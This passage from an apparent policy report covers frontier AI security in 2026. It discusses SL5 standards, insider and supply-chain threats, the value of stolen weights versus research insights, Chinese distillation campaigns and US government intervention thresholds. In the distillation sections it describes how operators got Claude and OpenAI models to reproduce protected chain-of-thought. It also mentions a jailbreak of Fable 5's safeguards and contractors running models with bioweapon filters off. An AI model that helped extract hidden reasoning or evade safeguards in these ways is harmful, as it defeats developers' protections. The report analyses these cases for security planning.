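The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is meant mainly for a laboratory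 close to automating its own AI research. It goes beyond RAND's original scope by covering sabotage as well as theft, along with research, software and the data that enters and leaves a model.

The draft's central idea is a network with no outside connections. Within it, computers that handle the weights sit in smaller enclaves, which run only approved software. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so even an attacker who defeats every other defence cannot quickly remove a large file. At one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to transfer.

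This design conflicts with how companies have begun to train models. A single site may not have enough power and cooling for the largest training runs, so developers connect several data centres over fast, long-distance links. The draft confines each enclave to one building and requires staff to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, and they have asked for evidence on whether encryption could make the links safe enough to use.

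They also leave open whether private vetting can keep out recruits of a foreign intelligence service, or whether developers would need classified contracts or new legal powers. They know of no reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Chip security is also limited. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and chip makers' commercial security claims generally exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to add features of this kind. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still treats hardware protection for weights as an unsolved problem and ranks defence against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

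RAND has since become more optimistic about securing data centres that only run finished models. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a company or agency could build such a facility to SL5 today with proven technology. Devices that let data pass in only one direction would separate its parts, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check critical components. Users would have to accept fixed software, few connections and tight limits on physical access. These conditions might suit an intelligence agency or an emergency service, but not a developer that trains new models and changes its code every day. RAND's researchers recommend detailed design and prototyping next, so their claim about feasibility still needs a practical test.

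Federal standards bodies are considering these ideas. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on data-centre security included the Task Force's SL5 requirements, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the centre now called CAISSI. Their inclusion does not mean that the government has adopted them.

### What developers say about their own security

Most public estimates put the leading developers well below SL5. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have some SL4 measures. The speaker stressed that companies did not publish this information. The estimate is also more than a year old, so developers may have improved since.

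The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, describes large differences between AI companies' security commitments. Some have committed to protecting model weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment on security. According to the report, current protection might not be enough against sophisticated attackers.

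Anthropic has published more detail than many companies. It uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL) and first applied the third level, ASL-3, to a model in May 2025. Earlier that month, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore required less protection against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to stop them, although some of Anthropic's individual measures may go further.

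The amendment matters for rented data centres. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights. Critics of the amendment asked whether this definition would cover thousands of technicians at cloud companies who have physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights. Defenders replied that the standard was still meant to stop attacks by such technicians. A planner would need to settle which reading is correct before relying on the standard, because the two imply very different levels of protection against a contractor.

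In October 2024, Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and access would expire. Researchers would get tools that did not expose the weights directly, and specialists would search offices for listening devices. The company said many of these measures were already in place but did not specify which. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, partly because it doubted that a single company could meet the highest security requirements without government help.

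Other commitments depend on future events. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures from RAND's report "if and when" its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. Reviewers gave the developer no credit for measurable security thresholds because it had set none. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended specific RAND security levels for models with certain abilities, but the recommendation does not show that the company has met those levels.

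An outsider therefore cannot rank the leading developers by security level from what they publish. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. But a government that wants a reliable comparison would have to inspect the companies or commission someone to do so.

### Shared buildings, suppliers and power

Much of the argument for special protection of AI data centres rests on their value. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an unprecedented concentration of expensive equipment, model weights, algorithms and training data in one kind of building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argues that China and Russia are likely to find these sites tempting targets for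 theft and sabotage. These are reasonable inferences about motive, but whether an attacker could succeed depends on how the buildings work.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, divides a data centre's computing systems into four zones. One holds the chips that train and run models, and another stores the data. An access zone connects both to the outside world, and a management zone lets administrators configure and monitor everything else. The management zone is especially sensitive because whoever controls it may control the other three. Servers contain a small separate processor that administrators use to restart and repair them remotely. An attacker who took over this processor could operate at a level below ordinary security software, and some attacks at that level survive a complete reinstallation of the server's software.

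Sharing a data centre creates further weaknesses. Several customers may use the same machines, or even parts of the same chip, so a flaw in the barriers between them could expose one customer's data to another. A hostile customer might also deliberately overload the power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in which customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator needs protection from programs that either of them might run. A developer can avoid some of these problems by renting a whole building, but it still has to trust the operator's staff.

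An AI developer's supply chain is vulnerable if it depends on a foreign supplier that could stop deliveries, or if a supplier's product has been tampered with. Dependence is fairly easy to establish. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a buyer can find out where its transformers, batteries and cooling equipment come from. Tampering is harder to prove because somebody has to find the altered part or code.

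There are public cases of software tampering. In December 2022 attackers inserted a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI developers use. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted harmful code on two popular sites for sharing software and models. Guo and Tomlinson cite both incidents. They also warn that states target servers, AI chips and network equipment to install hidden access or enable sabotage, but they cite no incident in that passage. A part's foreign origin is therefore a reason to inspect it, but is not on its own evidence of sabotage.

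Some industry claims have even less public evidence behind them. SecurityWeek reported an analysis in which the firm Lava Labs argued that a shortage of AI chips pushes new data centres towards less suitable chips, with weaker barriers between users and a higher risk of tampering. This is plausible, but it is one firm's assessment and does not show how many sites are affected.

Contractors are a better-documented weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026. A few workers at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.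 Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The workers misused the models, but nobody took weights or customer data. The incident shows that a supplier can expose a developer's best models even if it has no role in running the data centre.

Data centres depend on power and cooling, but there is little public analysis of either. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a hall that loses its cooling has to shut down quickly. Batteries and generators can cover a short power cut, but replacing a large transformer may take more than a year. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on the systems that control power and cooling could stop a data centre from working. Their draft focuses on the computers and leaves the details of power and cooling to a separate project, along with the site perimeter, the building and the staff.

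Sabotage might also be hard to recognise. Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Defective chips can produce wrong results without any error message, and a single failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted for weeks. If an attacker caused a few extra faults, operators could mistake them for ordinary ones. The sources that discuss this danger cite no public case at a frontier developer, so planners should treat it as plausible but not established.

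### Four events that test the case

The clearest public example of insider theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In 2022 and 2023 he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Prosecutors said that during this period he was also involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

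Ding's case supports RAND's concern about insiders, since he had legitimate access to much of what he took. The files contained plans for infrastructure, not the weights of a frontier model, which shows that thieves may want more than a finished model. The espionage charges required proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knew that he would, but not that an intelligence service had recruited him.

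The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board about the breach but did not announce it publicly. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The incident fits a later warning by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that know-how leaks through documents and conversations that developers guard less closely than model weights. There is no public evidence of how useful the stolen details were.

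A state at war can put commercial data centres out of action without defeating any digital defence. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. RAND's security levels do not cover this risk, because they concern theft. The buildings served ordinary cloud customers, however, and Amazon did not report that a frontier model was lost or a training run interrupted.

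On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). These three targets match the main routes in the planners' lists. The agency did not name a country, a company or an incident, and targeting does not mean that anything was lost. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), the NSA appeared to be responding to reports that it was weighing broad restrictions on AI research into cryptography. It therefore had a reason to present its work with the companies as protection.

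Other statements support the NSA's claim. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. These statements make foreign interest in the technology hard to doubt, although distillation does not require breaking into a data centre.

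None of the four events is a confirmed theft of frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because a skilled state attacker may go undetected for years, and a company or agency that discovered a theft might keep it secret.

In 2024 RAND identified one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models. Meta and Mistral had each given out a copy of the weights, and then relied on people at another organisation to keep it secure.

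## Which stolen components would help a rival most?

A rival would gain most quickly from the weights of an unreleased model, because it could run the finished model at once. Research insights, such as an unpublished training method, take longer to be useful but can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. A rival with plenty of chips and good researchers might therefore gain more from insights than from weights over several years. Model outputs are worth less than either, but American developers and agencies have accused foreign companies of taking them more often than anything else.

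### How the components compare

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes progress in AI to computing power, data and algorithms, the methods that turn computing power and data into capabilities. A thief who takes a model's weights gets the benefit of all three, while other stolen components save only part of the work.

The ranking below assumes the rival is a foreign developer with capable researchers but fewer advanced chips than its American competitors. The rates of decay are rough judgments.

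| Rank | Component | What a thief could do with it | What else the thief would need | How fast its value falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Run the model, remove its safeguards, train it further | The model's design, software to run it, chips with enough memory | Within months, once similar models are free to download |
| 2 | Training methods and other insights | Train better models on the same chips | Chips, data, researchers who can apply the method | Over months or years, until others publish or rediscover it |
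| 3 | Model outputs | Train another model to imitate the answers | A fairly strong model, continued access, chips for training | Within months, as newer models give better answers |
| 4 | Code | Run stolen weights, or avoid known failures in training | Similar chips and networks, or engineers to adapt the code | Over a year or two, as hardware changes |
| 5 | Training data | Skip the work of collecting and grading examples | Chips and training methods | Slowly for work by paid experts; public text is worth little from the start |
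| 6 | Chip designs | Make similar chips, or link chips in similar ways | An advanced factory and several years | Over several years |

Code ranks below outputs because much of it is specific to one company's machines. It is worth far more to a thief who also has the weights, who then doesn't have to write software to run them. Training code can also reveal methods, so part of its value belongs in the second row.

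Most of the text in a training set comes from sources a rival can collect itself. The expensive part is the material specialists wrote or graded. Feedback from live users may become even more important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers who keep their models' weights private could pull ahead by training directly on that feedback. A thief could copy the feedback collected so far but would not get the users who supply more of it every day.

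Chip designs would help a rival least because a design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip, and a rival that cannot buy the best chips usually cannot get a leading manufacturer to produce copies either. The files that Linwei Ding took from Google also described how to make thousands of chips work together. A rival could use that information sooner because it could apply it to chips it already has.

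### How long does it take to copy a model?

Weights are large and take time to copy, which gives defenders one of their few advantages. A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can copy it in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 9 days.

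A thief could finish the transfer overnight on the faster connection, before anybody looked at an alert. Limits on outgoing traffic matter because the slower connection would give defenders more than a week to notice the traffic and cut it off.

A connection limited to 10 megabits per second can still serve customers, because text is small. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so the connection could carry roughly 200 of these every second. A popular service needs much more than that, so its operator might put a separate limit on each group of machines. But if a hundred groups each held a copy of the weights, a thief who controlled them all could take a different piece from each and again finish in 2.2 hours. The operator therefore also has to monitor the total data leaving all the groups.

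Copying time also depends on the size of the file. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3 model as having 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CyberScoop. At one byte per parameter, it would take 26 days to copy at 10 megabits per second. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights, which would lower the model's quality somewhat, or avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive.

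Traffic limits do almost nothing to prevent the theft of research insights. A 20-page description of a training method might take up 100 kilobytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in less than a tenth of a second.

### How much computing power does a stolen method save?

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated this improvement at a factor of roughly two to six each year. If that factor is *g* and stolen methods move a rival forward by *t* years, the rival saves a fraction 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ of the computing power it would otherwise need.

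Suppose a rival plans to train a model on 60,000 chips for 100 days, which is 6 million chip-days, and then obtains through theft everything a leading developer learned in the past year. The rival would now need only 3 million chip-days for the same result at the low estimate, and 1 million at the high estimate. The theft would therefore reduce the computing needed by between half and five-sixths.

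A single stolen method would save much less. If ten equally useful improvements made up the year's progress, each would save between 7 and 16 per cent, or about 400,000 to 1 million chip-days. That is still equivalent to 4,000 to 10,000 extra chips for the length of the run.

Other estimates vary so much that a planner should not rely on a single figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same ability with different amounts of computing power. The median saving was about tenfold a year, but cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers called the method "quite unreliable". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, while an earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. These gains average about 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold a year, near the bottom of the range in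 the safety report.

The same researchers found that the gains were very uneven. At the computing levels of 2023, 72 per cent of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, replacing an older kind of network with the transformer. Google researchers had published that design in 2017, so rivals got the most valuable insight of the period without having to steal it. Most secrets are probably worth less than the yearly average, and a few may be worth far more. Researchers may not know which ones matter until they have tested them in a large training run, which makes security planning difficult.

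### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is the "teacher" and the model in training is the "student". Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that does it without permission goes through roughly these steps:

1. It gets access to the teacher. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese companies often use resellers known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.
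2. It sends the teacher a great many tasks in areas where it wants the student to improve, such as programming.
3. It saves the answers and, if it can get them, the written steps by which the teacher reached them (the chain of thought).
4. It discards poor answers. Sometimes it asks the teacher to do the grading.
5. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text piece by piece. If the teacher's next word was "therefore" and the student gave that word a 10 per cent chance, training adjusts the student's weights to raise the chance.
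6. It may then use the teacher to set practice tasks or to score the student's attempts, and train the student to do more of what scored well (reinforcement learning).

After training on many thousands of examples of another model's output, a student model gets better at tasks that the examples did not cover. The other model's written reasoning is especially useful because it contains intermediate steps that a short answer leaves out. Developers therefore hide or summarise this reasoning, and people trying to distil the model look for ways to get around that.

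Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one of these methods. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the original reasoning. OpenAI found something similar in a campaign that began in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

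### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (requests and the model's responses) with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September figures were much higher.

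| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

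These counts measure how heavily the companies used Claude, not how much they learned from it. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers its answers. The companies apparently saved only part of the traffic for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. However, Anthropic's own experiments produced substantial improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

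Distillers can also obtain outputs without contacting the developer. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other firms' applications. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered this trade harder to stop than direct campaigns.

The US government supports the accusations and has added to them. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained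 this way.

Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI makes freely available. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make it harder to judge how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

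How well distillation works is also in dispute. In an April memorandum, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, many observers doubted that distillation could account for its abilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained the model on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). In September, OpenAI linked Moonshot to part of the July campaign but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*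 (2026).

### The replies, and the dispute over theft

The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop about Kimi K3.

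China's Ministry of Commerce answered for them in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) said the American accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the release of American and Chinese models, presumably to suggest there was too little time for copying. This argument is weak if distillation can begin as soon as a model is on sale. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

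The ministry's charge of a double standard has more support. In July the American company Thinking Machines Lab said it had used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later stages of training its own model, which critics described as distillation (Asia Times). The cases differ somewhat, because Moonshot lets anyone download that model, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. Anthropic's critics have also pointed out that it trained its models on large amounts of copyrighted material.

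Those who call distillation theft emphasise the deception and the commercial harm. A Just Security article quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributed part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". The article proposes escalating gradually under existing laws. Opponents reply that the developer still has its model and sells answers to the public, and that the whole industry uses the technique.

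Much of this disagreement comes from treating the technique and the means of access as one issue. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, but not obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. Using stolen payment cards is fraud whatever the buyer does with the answers. A company that buys access honestly and trains a model on ordinary answers may have broken a contract, but that is harder to describe as theft. Extracting hidden reasoning through fake accounts is the strongest case for calling it theft, because the developer tried to keep that material secret.

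### Should planners guard weights or insights first?

Supporters of guarding weights first can cite RAND's 2024 report, which focused on them. A stolen copy is useful immediately, and nobody can take it back. Weights are also easier to defend than research insights because they are stored in a limited number of places and are slow to copy, whereas protecting insights disrupts daily research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stolen insights would help a rival more than the weights of current models. He expected those weights to be out of date soon, while the methods then under development would go into much more powerful models. But he thought the theft of weights would become a grave danger once models could automate AI research.

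The two sides therefore disagree partly about timing. Once a model can do good research, it will produce new methods for whoever runs it, so stealing its weights also yields insights. Early signs of this have appeared even without stolen weights. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help research the design of Alibaba's own models.

One way to test the argument is to look at the gap between open and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so stolen weights help a rival only to the extent that they outperform the best open one. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, put the best open model 3.4 months behind, compared with a peak of 9.8 months for a model from December 2024.

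These figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, or the questions may have ended up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

On any of these estimates, the stolen weights of a model already on sale would lose most of their advantage within a year. This only partly supports the argument for guarding insights. If rivals catch up by discovering the same methods independently, a stolen method also goes out of date quickly. If they catch up by distillation, better defences against distillation would widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable.

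The gap also does not cover models that the public cannot use. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. A rival that wanted such a model's full abilities would have to take the weights, and could then have those abilities months before anything similar was available. That lead may be brief in some fields. In September Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

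Chinese developers are short of advanced AI chips because the United States restricts their sale to China, so they need to save computing power above all. In the earlier example, stolen weights would save the rival the whole run of 6 million chip-days, but only for that model. A year's worth of stolen methods would save 3 to 5 million chip-days on that run and a similar share of the next, so after two runs the methods would have saved at least as much as the weights. This assumes that the rival would not have found the methods itself in the meantime.

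It also assumes that the methods work equally well on smaller runs, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a decade of improvements might reduce the compute needed for very small training runs by a factor of only 20, compared with thousands at large scale. A rival with too few chips for a large run might therefore gain less from a leading developer's methods than the average suggests.

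Running a stolen model also takes chips, but the number depends on its use. A single server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold a one-terabyte model. An intelligence agency could use the model for hacking with a modest number of servers. A company offering it to millions of customers would need many thousands of chips and might be unable to get them. A rival's shortage of chips therefore gives a government worried mainly about military and intelligence use little reason to relax its protection of weights.

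Distillation lets a rival avoid part of the chip shortage, because the teacher model's answers come from chips run by the American developer or its cloud provider. The rival still has to train the student model on its own chips, so Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation. The company has long supported such controls, so the argument suits its policy position, but the technical point is sound.

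The chip shortage may be less severe than the export rules suggest. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (The Next Web). In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that loopholes might have let the most advanced chips reach companies tied to China's military (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). If they are right, rivals have more chips on which to use stolen training methods, which makes those methods more useful to them than the restrictions suggest.

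## At what point does the government step in?

The United States has one formal trigger for closer government attention to a new AI model, a classified test of hacking ability that Executive Order 14409 called for in June 2026. Under the order, a developer whose model reaches the test's threshold can still decline to cooperate. The two most forceful interventions of 2026 happened outside this process. In June the Commerce Department used export law to block access to two of Anthropic's models, and later in the year, according to press reports, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

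### Three kinds of threshold

A government can decide when to act based on what a model can do, how much security it needs, or what has already gone wrong. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as a score on a hacking test, at which government action begins. A protection threshold is a level of required security that a company could not reach without government help. An incident threshold is how severe an attack or accident must be before a company has to report it or the government responds.

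A model can pass any one of these thresholds without passing the others. Suppose a developer trains a model named Kestrel, and the government sets the capability threshold at 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. Kestrel solves 72, so it passes. But the intelligence services see only criminal groups interested in it, and the developer already guards the weights at SL3 on RAND's scale, which should stop such groups. The company needs no help with security, and nobody has broken in.

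Suppose Kestrel solves only 45 tasks, but its developer has begun using it to design better models and a foreign state has made stealing it a top priority. Kestrel then needs security close to SL5, which RAND thought a company would probably need government help to reach, so it passes the protection threshold despite its unremarkable hacking score. If instead no state wants Kestrel, but a contractor copies the weights and posts them online, it may pass only the incident threshold.

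Each threshold also requires different information. A developer can measure a model's abilities before releasing it. Judging how much protection the model needs requires knowing who is trying to steal it, and intelligence agencies are more likely to know that than the developer. An incident threshold works only after an incident has happened and someone has noticed it.

Congress dropped the House bill's search for protection thresholds, and the executive order of June 2026 sets a capability threshold.

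### How Executive Order 14409 works

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the company withheld the model from the public and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. These organisations could then repair the flaws before criminals or foreign states found them. President Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a government process based on a similar idea. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up.

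The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not specify the tasks, but a test of this kind might require a model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and then take over a simulated network. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass or fail the test. It also makes it harder for companies to know what the government expects, as deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a set of expert reactions from the Atlantic Council think tank.

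The order also left the agencies to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They could pick a fixed level of ability or a lead over the models already available. A fixed level would cover more models every year as the field improved, eventually including quite ordinary ones. A relative threshold would cover only the most capable models, and a model could lose the label once others caught up.

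The NSA's director then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development but cannot refuse the label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the NSA uses "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

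The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, although some accounts of the order say it ends at public release. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government testing could start on 1 September, two months before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

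The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to let defenders, especially those who run critical infrastructure, use a powerful hacking model before attackers can. Under another section of the order, operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better defensive tools. Safa Shahwan Edwards, an Atlantic Council expert, warned that many such organisations lack the capacity to make full use of these tools.

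The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the basis for a licence, but they keep their existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The 30-day limit was a concession to people who feared delay. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. Raul Brens Jr., another of the Atlantic Council's experts, doubted that 30 days was enough, because the government had taken about 60 days to respond to Mythos.

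In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three possible gaps in coverage. Major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Agencies also have to pay for the order's new tasks from their existing budgets.

### A hacking score does not set a level of protection

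The order's threshold is based on what a model can do and does not determine how well the developer has to guard it. The NSA's designation of a covered frontier model would be the same whether the model had SL2 or SL4 defences. Google DeepMind's safety framework, by contrast, links the security required for a model to its capabilities.

A high score on a hacking test is a good reason for stronger protection, but a model might score poorly and still need it because it could speed up AI research or help somebody design a biological weapon. H.R. 3919 would have covered such abilities, but the order does not.

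Under section 3, the access that a developer gives the government must meet appropriate requirements for cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality. These requirements matter because early access creates new places to attack. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become targets themselves. Each trusted partner also adds employees and computers that an attacker could exploit, even if the partner can only query the model and never holds its weights.

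### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5, a model it had recently released to the public, and its more restricted relative, Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate American from foreign users at that scale, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

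Accounts of the trigger differ. According to Kim's summary in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The accounts are compatible because a jailbreak would let a foreign intelligence officer use abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block.

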